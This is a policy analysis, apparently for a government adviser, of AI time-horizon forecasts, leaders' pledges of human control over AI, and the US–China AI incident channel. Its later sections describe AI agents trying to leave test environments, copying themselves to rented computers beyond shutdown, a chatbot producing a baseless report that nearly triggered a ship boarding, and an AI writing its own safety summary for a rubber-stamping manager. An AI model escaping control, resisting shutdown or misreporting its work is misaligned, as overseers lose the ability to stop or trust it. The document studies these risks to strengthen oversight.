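At 2,000 hours a year, a working month is about 167 hours. That is 6.2 times as long as 27 hours, or about 2.6 doublings, which would take about 9.5 months at 3.6 months each. If the trend holds, a public model will reach a horizon of one working month in early September 2027, about two months before Britain hosts the G20 summit.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is only 1.2 doublings, so it would move the September date by a little over four months.

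*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a different problem, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. For AI, tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult than those that take two minutes, so part of the early growth in horizons required little improvement in ability. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length, which is reassuring for recent measurements. The study doesn't show whether this is also true of tasks that take a month.

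The most damaging criticism is that the projections overstate how well AI does real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons that people had projected from METR's chart and a general index of AI ability with data OpenAI and Google released on AI use inside their companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Workplace tasks are messier than test tasks, so some gap was to be expected, but this one is very large.

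The table shows how the date changes under each of these assumptions, counting from 20 November 2026. The last row uses Naam's ratio for OpenAI, although he calculated it at a different level of reliability.

| Assumption | Starting horizon | Doubling time | A working month by |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's November figures | 27 hours | 3.6 months | September 2027 |
| True horizon 2.3 times longer | 62 hours | 3.6 months | April 2027 |
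| True horizon 2.3 times shorter | 12 hours | 3.6 months | January 2028 |
| Growth returns to the rate since 2019 | 27 hours | 6.4 months | April 2028 |
| True horizon 33 times shorter | 49 minutes | 3.6 months | March 2029 |

Even a 33-fold error in the starting point delays the result by only a year and a half, because growth is exponential. An error in the growth rate is more serious, and Naam thinks there is one. He found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. If that continues, the last row is too early, perhaps by years. Four months is a short period to judge from, but a government adviser should follow the growth rate more closely than any other part of his argument.

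### From long tasks to self-improvement

If the trend does hold and a model reaches 167 hours next September, it would complete about half of a set of well-specified technical tasks that each take a newcomer a month. An AI that builds its successor without help would have to be much more capable than that.

Much of what AI still lacks is judgement. Developers can train AI intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it is harder to check whether a new research direction is good. METR tried some tasks of this kind, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. If AI can write all the code but can't tell which experiments are worth running, people are still directing the research. I don't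 think sceptics can safely rely on this weakness, though, because METR also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, and a company with enough chips could make up for some poor judgement by trying more ideas.

Reliability also matters, because a project that needed five month-long steps in a row, each with an even chance of success, would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. Retrying helps where someone can spot the failures, but not on tasks that an agent always fails. METR found that on tasks near the limit of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

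The trend also depends on how much companies invest. Horizons grew while spending on chips and researchers was growing, and they could grow more slowly if that spending levelled off. They could grow faster than the trend if AI begins to do most of the research. The AI Security Institute also found that giving agents more compute during a test changes both their scores and how fast the frontier seems to move.

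Time horizons bear indirectly on whether people can control AI. They measure what a model can do, and an obedient model and a disobedient one could have the same horizon. Oversight does get harder as people hand over longer tasks, because AI does more work between checks and the supervisor has more to review afterwards. How much harder depends on the supervisor's tools, which METR's curve doesn't measure.

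### How far experts disagree

Two well-informed people drew quite different conclusions from the same year of progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews many leading AI researchers, had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid advance in mathematics was a major reason.

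The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation later, with a median date of 2040. He gave that estimate in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November. He also gave about a 20 per cent chance that an "intelligence explosion" would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

The main disagreement between them is probably about whether AI's success in mathematics will extend to other fields. A proof needs little besides thought, and a computer can check it. AI research also needs experiments on expensive chips, and most other work needs contact with people and physical things. Someone who thinks intelligence is the main bottleneck will expect other fields to follow mathematics quickly, while someone who thinks experiments and data matter as much will expect progress to be held up by the wait for them.

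For a head of government, though, the disagreement is smaller than the dates suggest, because even Erdil, the more sceptical of the two, sees a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years. Few governments would ignore a one-in-five chance of a war. An intelligence explosion need not end in catastrophe, and estimates of catastrophe are even less well founded. AJ Bell reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI poses a species-ending risk within ten years at more than 10 per cent. That is a considered personal judgement, but there is no record of similar events from which to calculate such a number.

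The closest thing to an official expert view is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than 100 experts help to write. Its February 2026 edition treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as plausible before 2030, and describes wide disagreement about how likely a loss of control is. The edition is a useful guide to what experts dispute, but its account of the technology is badly out of date because so much happened after February.

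### Von der Leyen's forecast for 2026

The period covered by one leader's forecast is nearly over. On 20 May 2025, at the EU's annual budget conference in Brussels, Ursula von der Leyen said that when governments negotiated the current EU budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." She was arguing for a more flexible budget, since nobody could know what technology would need money several years later.

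Researchers wanted to know whom von der Leyen meant by "we". The Commission answered a request for documents by citing its staff's professional knowledge and a review of the literature. In November 2025 dozens of scientists signed an open letter asking her to retract the claim. They objected that it was based on marketing statements by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rather than on science. She does not appear to have retracted it.

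By December 2026 the forecast looks better than its critics expected. Clark lists the Navier–Stokes equations, the Jacobian conjecture and several problems posed by Paul Erdős among those for which AI proposed solutions, often supplying the central insight. In mathematics and programming, AI has at least matched ordinary human reasoning. It is weaker elsewhere. When METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, a direct test of reasoning, they did worse than people.

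However, von der Leyen said "approach", and a system can approach human reasoning while falling short of it in places. On the ordinary meaning of her words, she was right, although a prediction that AI would match human reasoning across the board would have been wrong.

The scientists were still right to question the evidence. A forecast can come true even if the reasons for it were poor, and company leaders have been wrong as well as right. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, which was too soon for the software industry as a whole. But the letter's signatories were too quick to dismiss the claim because of a commercial motive. On this question, the people selling AI were closer than the older expectation of 2050, probably because they had already seen what their next models could do.

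## What leaders mean by keeping AI under human control

Leaders who disagree about how soon AI might become too capable for people to oversee still tend to demand that it stay under human control. Burnham, Wong and Xi Jinping have all called for this, and Trump's treasury secretary has credited him with an agreement to keep people involved in military decisions. Human control broadly means that people can direct, correct and stop an AI system. But leaders use the phrase for at least three different things, and a government can have any one of them without the others.

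### Force, oversight and political control

Control over force means that a person, not a machine, decides whether to attack. Oversight means that people can watch a given AI system, notice when it goes wrong, and correct or stop it. Political control means that elected governments decide how fast AI develops and in what direction.

A country could easily have control over force without oversight. It might require an officer to approve every missile launch while its companies ran AI agents that nobody could reliably shut down. The reverse already happens on many American warships, which carry a gun called the Phalanx. In automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot, because a sailor would be too slow. The crew still has oversight because they can switch the gun off.

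Political control is also separate from the technical ability to supervise or stop an AI. A parliament could vote, after a full debate, to build superintelligence as fast as possible even though nobody knew how to supervise it. A company that could stop any of its models within seconds might still set its own pace without consulting a government.

Burnham said AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", according to the Prime Minister's Office. China has no competitive national elections, so Xi could accept only a looser version, in which any government, elected or not, may shape AI's future. Under that version, a state that directed its AI companies towards mass surveillance would still count as having AI under control.

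### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

The clearest agreement between the great powers is a single sentence about nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, published nearly the same words in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), and added that control should lie with humans "instead of AI".

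Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. One reporter pointed out that China had recently declined to endorse a text on military AI at a conference in Seoul, and asked whether its position had changed. Sullivan replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside", referring to the Californian town where Biden and Xi had met a year earlier (*On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, White House, 2024).

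The sentence covers the decision to use the weapons but not the information behind it. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If an AI system had presented such a warning to a president as a certainty, and the president had then ordered a launch, a human would still have made the decision and the Lima statement would have made no difference. American policy was already stricter. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to both informing and carrying out the president's decision.

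Sullivan thought the danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in this field. He saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, and he did not claim that the statement had averted a disaster.

### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the APEC summit. The next day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. All three versions appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

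They are different promises. A rule about "any military decisions" would cover the Phalanx gun, and presumably software that plans routes for supply lorries, so the United States would have broken it from the first day. Bessent more likely meant the versions that include "major". "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who only watches a screen is involved. Bessent's first version, read literally, has SI making the decisions.

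China's account sounds more like a call for oversight of AI in general than a rule about force. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article does not mention military decisions. It presents the sentence as Xi's opinion, although it does record an agreement on an action plan for relations between the two countries.

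Xi did not necessarily refuse. Official accounts of summits are selective, and Beijing may prefer not to discuss its armed forces in public. But an American minister's television interview would be Washington's best evidence that the understanding existed if it ever accused China of breaking it.

Trump's own description was even vaguer. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a second-hand account of his NBC interview, quotes him as saying that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition".

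| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions" or "major military actions" |
| Role of people | Control | To be "involved" |
| American account | Written White House statement | Interviews with Bessent and Trump |
| Chinese account | Nearly identical sentence | Nothing on military decisions |

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The hardest word to define is "major", which could refer to the number of people at risk, the type of weapon, the rank of the target or the chance of starting a war. If an army released 500 small drones that each picked their own target, no single attack would be major, but all of them together might be. An AI that shut down a country's power grid could kill people in hospitals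 without firing a weapon. "Launched" refers to the beginning of an operation, so an officer could approve a major campaign on Monday and leave the AI to choose targets for the rest of the week.

### Burnham's four guardrails

Burnham's proposals are about oversight and political control. He wants countries to agree on four guardrails, and AISI was due to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit. A press release describes each guardrail in a few lines, and the transcript that Byrne published adds some explanation. Until AISI's details exist, readers have to infer part of what a company or state would need to do to meet the guardrails.

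The first guardrail is that AI does what people want and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". Burnham described this to the committee as control "at every level". A company would need evidence that its model follows instructions even when nothing suggests that anyone is watching. It would also have to keep records of what its AI agents do, have people or other software check them, and be able to quickly cut an agent off from its computers and passwords. A state would have to decide how much evidence is enough and give an official the power to order a shutdown.

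According to The Straits Times, AISI says current safety methods have "significant limitations". If AISI is right, nobody yet knows how to meet this guardrail in full for much more capable models. Taken strictly, the guardrail would then stop companies from building such models until the methods improve, which Burnham hasn't said he wants. "What we want" is also ambiguous, because a model that helps a fraudster write convincing emails is doing what its user wants. A usable standard would have to rank the wishes of users, developers and governments for cases where they conflict.

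The second guardrail is transparency. Developers should tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly. The British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is a model for this. It would require organisations that run essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A similar law for AI would need a deadline, an office to receive the reports, and penalties. Defining an incident would be the difficult part. A cyberattack usually has a victim, but an AI agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails has harmed nobody. Governments would probably most like to hear about near misses like this, but a company could honestly leave them out of its reports unless the law covered them, as aviation rules do.

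Third, Burnham wants independent experts to be able to check that developers are managing the risks. He suggested that they might work inside the AI companies. A company would have to give them access to its unreleased models, internal records and staff, and accept that they may publish unwelcome findings. A government would have to give them a legal right of entry, which AISI lacks, and pay them in a way that doesn't depend on pleasing the company. As worded, the proposal has the experts check how developers manage risk, so a company with excellent procedures could pass and still build a dangerous model, because good procedures don't help much against a problem that nobody has thought of.

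Byrne asked Burnham whether the companies would go along with this, given that Anthropic had just redacted an evaluator's evidence. Burnham answered that people in the companies were calling for intervention, and said, "Even they are becoming worried." That is encouraging, but it doesn't settle Byrne's narrower question, because a company can sincerely want rules for its industry and still keep its own secrets until the rules also bind its competitors.

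The last guardrail is that the public can be confident that AI is a force for good, "built for science and medicine" and kept away from bad actors. Public confidence is an odd requirement, because people's confidence in a product may not match its safety. Keeping AI away from bad actors is more practical, and would require a company to check who its customers are, block some uses, and protect its models from theft. The company probably could not release its most capable models for anyone to download, since it could not take them back. Many Chinese companies release their models this way, so they would have to give up more than most of their American rivals.

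Governments would also have to agree on who the bad actors are. In the same interview where he praised the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said cyberattackers were using them. An American list might well include some Chinese companies, and China's government would have to sign the agreement.

None of the four guardrails mentions military force or would give an elected government the power to decide how fast AI develops. A company could meet all four and then double its pace. Ministers would learn what was happening from transparency and outside checks, but they would still need a law that let them refuse or delay a project. Burnham has set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. It can settle British policy, but the companies whose pace worries him most are largely American.

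### A thousand targets in a day

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 tested human control over the use of force. Maven, which the American company Palantir supplies to the US military, uses AI to help find and select targets. It helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Anthropic's model Claude reportedly ran inside Maven at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

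A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If ten commanders had shared the work round the clock, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. These figures may understate the time spent on review, since officers could have examined many of the targets weeks before the war. But an officer with 14 minutes can do little more than read what the system displays.

One of the strikes hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir denies there is any evidence of a fault in its software (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Both accounts could be true, because software can work correctly with old information. People made the same mistake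 without AI in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and American officials blamed out-of-date maps. AI speeds up target selection, which leaves less time for someone to notice that a building on the list is now a school.

If Amodei is right about the final decision, the United States had control over force in the formal sense. It also had political control, because an elected government chose to fight the war and use Maven in it. Oversight is much more doubtful. American forces could have switched Maven off, but that would have helped only if someone had noticed the error before the missile landed. Amodei said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, so one of the developers could not check its own system's work.

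The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, would not have prevented the strike, because a person was involved. A stronger rule would require that the person have enough time to decide, some information from outside the AI, and the authority to refuse without justifying the delay. Investigators could then check how often officers had rejected the system's suggestions. A rejection rate near zero would suggest either that the suggestions were very good or that officers were approving them as a formality, and reviewing a sample of old cases would help show which.

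### Defence that cannot wait for approval

In cyber defence, by contrast, waiting for a person to approve a response may allow the damage to happen. In January 2003, long before attackers had modern AI, a worm called Slammer infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet in about ten minutes. The latest British budget included £500 million for a group of projects, including AI-powered cyber defences, so Burnham's own government is paying for systems that may have to act before anyone can respond.

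Engineers distinguish between a human "in the loop", who must approve an action before the system takes it, and a human "on the loop", who can stop the system while it acts. Neither arrangement works against a cyberattack that is over in seconds, but people can still set limits in advance. For example, they can allow a defensive system to disconnect office computers but never the machines in an intensive care ward, and make sure that staff can undo whatever it does. This is a reasonable form of oversight even though nobody approves the individual actions. It fails if an attacker can trick the system into cutting off the services it protects, so someone has to test for that beforehand.

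Control over force matters little while the system only blocks traffic on its owner's network, but it matters a great deal if the system strikes back. An automated counter-attack could damage a hospital whose computers the attacker had hijacked, or hit an uninvolved country. A large-scale counter-attack by a military system would probably be a "major military action" in Bessent's sense, but the understanding leaves the two governments free to disagree. They could settle this case fairly easily by agreeing that automated defences may isolate and repair affected computers, but that only a person may order an attack on someone else's network.

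### The manager's signature

Byrne asked Burnham about companies using AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". A company's AI could design its next model by choosing the experiments, writing the code, running the tests and summarising the results in ten pages. If a manager read and signed that summary, the company could truthfully say it had a human in the loop.

The process would still count as recursive self-improvement, because the manager does so little of the work. Whether the company has oversight depends on what the manager could find out by asking. If the AI wrote both the design and the report on its safety, a flaw in the AI could affect both, and the manager would have no independent evidence of whether the design is safe. The manager would also face commercial pressure to sign, since refusing might delay the company by months while competitors carry on.

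An outside evaluator could test how reliable the manager's approval is by planting known flaws in some of the designs and counting how many the manager catches. This would show whether a manager who approved 50 designs in a row had seen 50 good ones or had stopped reading them. Burnham's idea of placing experts inside the companies would make such a test possible.

Even with a very good manager, the public would have no say, because the manager works for the company and no elected government has to know that the new model exists. This case worries Burnham most, and the Lima and Shenzhen agreements do not cover it because no one is using force.

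### A phrase that everyone can accept

A sceptic could argue that leaders agree on human control only because the phrase is vague. Xi can endorse it without accepting elections, and Trump can endorse guardrails and reject regulation on the same day. BigGo Finance quotes him on the day of the Shenzhen meeting as opposing "strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI". Burnham has used the ambiguity on purpose, telling the committee that he was borrowing Trump's word "guardrails" because "then we are all talking the same language". If each leader would withdraw once the phrase was defined, the agreement restrains nobody, and it may do harm by persuading the public that governments have dealt with the problem.

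When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan for more detail, he gave the usual reply. "You need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there," he said. This approach worked for protecting the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to protect it but set no limits on the chemicals destroying it, and the Montreal Protocol added those limits two and a half years later. The approach has failed for autonomous weapons, which states began discussing at the UN in 2014. Ten years later, they still disagreed about what "meaningful human control" required.

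The ozone negotiators could count tonnes of a few chemicals that a small number of companies made. Human control has no comparable unit, although some parts of it can be measured, such as the minutes a person spends on each target or the share of planted flaws that a reviewer catches. Negotiating over it is therefore more like the weapons talks than the ozone talks, but perhaps not hopeless.

Events since Lima only partly support Sullivan. He admitted in 2024 that he had no assurance Trump would continue the agreement. Two years later, if Bessent's account is right, Trump and Xi extended the idea from nuclear weapons to military action in general, so it survived a change of president. But the broader version was no clearer. It replaced human "control" with humans being "involved", and the two governments did not publish matching texts as they had before.

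A vague agreement is better than none if governments treat it as unfinished and set a date for defining its terms. They may have less time than the ozone negotiators did. If AI's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 300-fold in two and a half years, from tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours to tasks that take more than four years of work.

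## The US–China dialogue and the channel for AI incidents

US and Chinese officials will have to meet and negotiate the wording if their countries are ever to agree on what human control means. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue on AI and an incident channel, both of which could help. Each government would use the channel to warn the other that something had gone seriously wrong. The channel is more urgent because it has to work when an incident occurs, while the dialogue can start late without much harm.

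### From Geneva to Washington

Researchers at Fudan University trace the talks to November 2023, when Biden and Xi met near San Francisco. Officials then held one round in Geneva, on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao of the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement.

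Biden and Xi reviewed the work on AI risks when they met in Lima that November, according to the White House, but no second round of talks followed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks on the subject.

Trump and Xi held their first meeting of 2026 in Beijing in May. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that they had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). By July, officials were planning to hold it before Xi's visit to Washington. Asia Times (2026) reported a theory, popular with Chinese state media, that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was pulling ahead. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a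 conference in Shanghai. The theory is hard to reconcile with an American lead of several months in the technology itself, though Washington could still have worried about losing customers and allies.

The talks took place in New York on 20 September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, to discuss mainly trade but also AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported. At the talks, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

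The AI talks had thus moved from diplomats and security officials to the people who negotiate tariffs. The clear advantage is that Bessent and He meet often and can reach their leaders quickly. But a trade dispute could now interrupt the AI talks as well. China has let a separate dispute interrupt talks before, when it suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022 because the Speaker of the House of Representatives had visited Taiwan.

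Two days before the New York meeting, CNN reported that a chatbot's error had nearly led the US military to board a Chinese cargo ship. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, retells CNN's account. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an American military analyst used the chatbot to study the ship, and it produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for the boarding when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment.

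The commentary suggests that this scare produced the incident channel, but its only evidence is the order of the dates, and the two governments had been planning AI talks since at least July. A channel would probably not have helped with the ship, because no one in the American command knew until the last moment that there was an AI error to report.

### The two texts of September

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments published separate accounts of what the leaders had agreed, rather than a joint document. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September. China's account appeared the next day in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of the eight.

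| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" in place of "SI" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | "in November 2026" |
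| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such item |

The sentences in the two texts are so alike that officials probably worked from one draft. The texts should cover the same incidents, unless a later official takes "SI" to mean only superintelligence. Under that reading, there would be no incidents to report yet.

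A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording ("by"), but the Chinese wording ("in") commits both sides to a particular month. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, which implies that they counted the New York talks as the first.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other.

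The governments differ more in what they say the dialogue is for. Bessent described the American agenda on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that he had earlier suggested they might also discuss how to deal with AI agents that nobody can control and with terrorists or criminals who use AI to obtain cyber or biological weapons.

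None of these subjects is in China's summary. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted the absence of testing and human authority. The omission is weak evidence of disagreement, because the summary's list is short and leaves out other things too. For example, it does not mention coal, although the White House announced that China would import at least 10 million tonnes of it from the United States, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Still, if Beijing later declined to discuss how its companies test their models, Washington could not point to a Chinese document in which China had promised to do so.

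The best guide to China's own aims is 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. A person close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that time had been very short in September, so the two sides had left the details for November. The commentary set out three subjects for that meeting:

- a shared way of grading AI risks, including what counts as a major one
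- rules on which incidents to report, how soon and with what information, and on what happens to a side that fails to report
- a larger part for China and other countries in discussions of AI

This goes further on reporting than anything Bessent has proposed in public, since he has not mentioned consequences for failing to report. The governments are furthest apart on the last subject. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Two days later, Guo called for the United Nations to have a central role.

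### The exchange promised for November

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. Bessent said in his November speech that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. On 17 November, two days before that meeting, the governments had not announced a separate date for the dialogue, EconoTimes reported.

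Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they "both have a strong interest" in it, according to BigGo Finance. Bessent, who had made the trip, described an understanding about military decisions. Xinhua did not mention the dialogue or the incident channel in its account of the meeting.

By early December neither government appeared to have published a date, a list of delegates or any results for a separate session. If the leaders' own conversation was the November exchange, the governments kept their promise but made nothing public about how the channel would work. Otherwise, they seem to have missed the date in the Chinese text. Officials may also have met in private, although the two governments have been open about similar meetings. For example, BigGo Finance reported within a week that the trade council they set up this year had met on 13 November.

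At a Brookings Institution event in October, American specialists Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and Kyle Chan of Brookings wanted the November meeting to start a structured, continuing dialogue and to give the two sides a way to talk about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Chan thought both were feasible, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). There is no public sign of either so far. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce there, AsiaOne reported.

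### The steps from accident to response

A warning helps only if someone detects the incident, decides it is serious enough to report, and sends the right information to a person who can act, and that person responds sensibly.

Companies usually have to detect incidents, because they run the models and keep the records of what the models do. A government then needs the company to tell it about the incident. Neither September text requires companies to do anything, so each government would have to rely on its own laws or on goodwill.

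Deciding which incidents to report is harder. According to Huxiu, a British research group had recorded 1,664 cases of AI acting out of control by August 2026, including 306 in July, or about ten a day. Recipients would soon stop reading the reports if governments passed on every case, but if governments reported only catastrophes, years might go by before anyone found out whether the channel worked.

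Bessent says the channel would cover "serious" incidents, while the earlier American proposal covered threats to national security. Huxiu reports that the main dispute is over who decides which incidents qualify, and that China doesn't want one side to define this alone. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice. They might avoid the dispute by asking whether the other government could mistake an incident for a deliberate attack. Officials can often answer that without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

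The recipient should be a named office with staff on duty at all hours. Neither government has said which office that would be. The channel will also be of little use if the recipient may refuse to answer. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

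The message has to help the recipient limit the damage and tell an accident from an attack. But a full account of how an AI broke into a system would also teach the recipient how to do it. Chan therefore proposes "selective sharing". He would begin with limited information about incidents of concern, some of it already public, and add to it as the two sides gained experience. This would get officials used to the channel before they had to use it under pressure. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly.

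Nobody has published anything about the response to an alert. LaRoche thinks this gap is dangerous too, because without a shared understanding of that response, a government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. For instance, it might see the other side disconnecting its networks and conclude that a strike was coming.

The governments have publicly agreed only that the channel will exist. Bessent has added that either side could use it to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, but every other step is undecided.

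### What the Cold War agreements required

People have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a teleprinter link. The two governments agreed to set it up in June 1963, after messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Each side wrote in its own language.

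The 1963 memorandum required each government to keep its end of the line working at all times and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. It did not require either government to send anything, and it did not define an emergency. The operators kept in practice by exchanging test messages every hour.

Eight years later, in September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon had to make every effort to make it harmless or destroy it. Each side also had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems, and interference with those systems, if either could create a risk of nuclear war. They would mainly use the hotline for urgent messages.

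| Step | Hotline, 1963 | Accidents agreement, 1971 | US–China channel, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | No rule | Covers each side's own weapons and what its warning systems pick up | No public rule |
| Threshold | Left to the sender | A risk of nuclear war | "Serious", without a definition |
| Recipient | Head of government | Hotline, for urgent messages | No named office |
| Content | Left to the sender | Notice of the incident; either side may ask for more | No public rule |
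| Response | No rule | The owner tries to make the weapon harmless | No public rule |

The history gives some support to Chan's gradual approach, because the superpowers built a line first and agreed on what to report later. Although the 1963 text was vague about when to use the line, it specified who would receive the messages and who would keep the equipment running. The American and Chinese governments have yet to settle those details publicly.

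The comparison with AI fails in several ways. In 1971, both governments owned their nuclear weapons and knew roughly where each one was, whereas private companies own most frontier AI models, so a government may be among the last to learn of an accident. A nuclear explosion is also unmistakable, and instruments can detect it from thousands of miles away. A break-in by an AI agent may go unnoticed for weeks, and it can look the same as one by a human spy.

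The duty to render a weapon harmless also depends on the owner being able to find it and switch it off. A developer may be unable to shut down an agent that has copied itself to rented computers in six countries. Nuclear accidents were so rare and so terrible that the two sides hardly needed to discuss whether to report one. Most AI incidents are minor, but nobody can be sure at first which ones will become serious.

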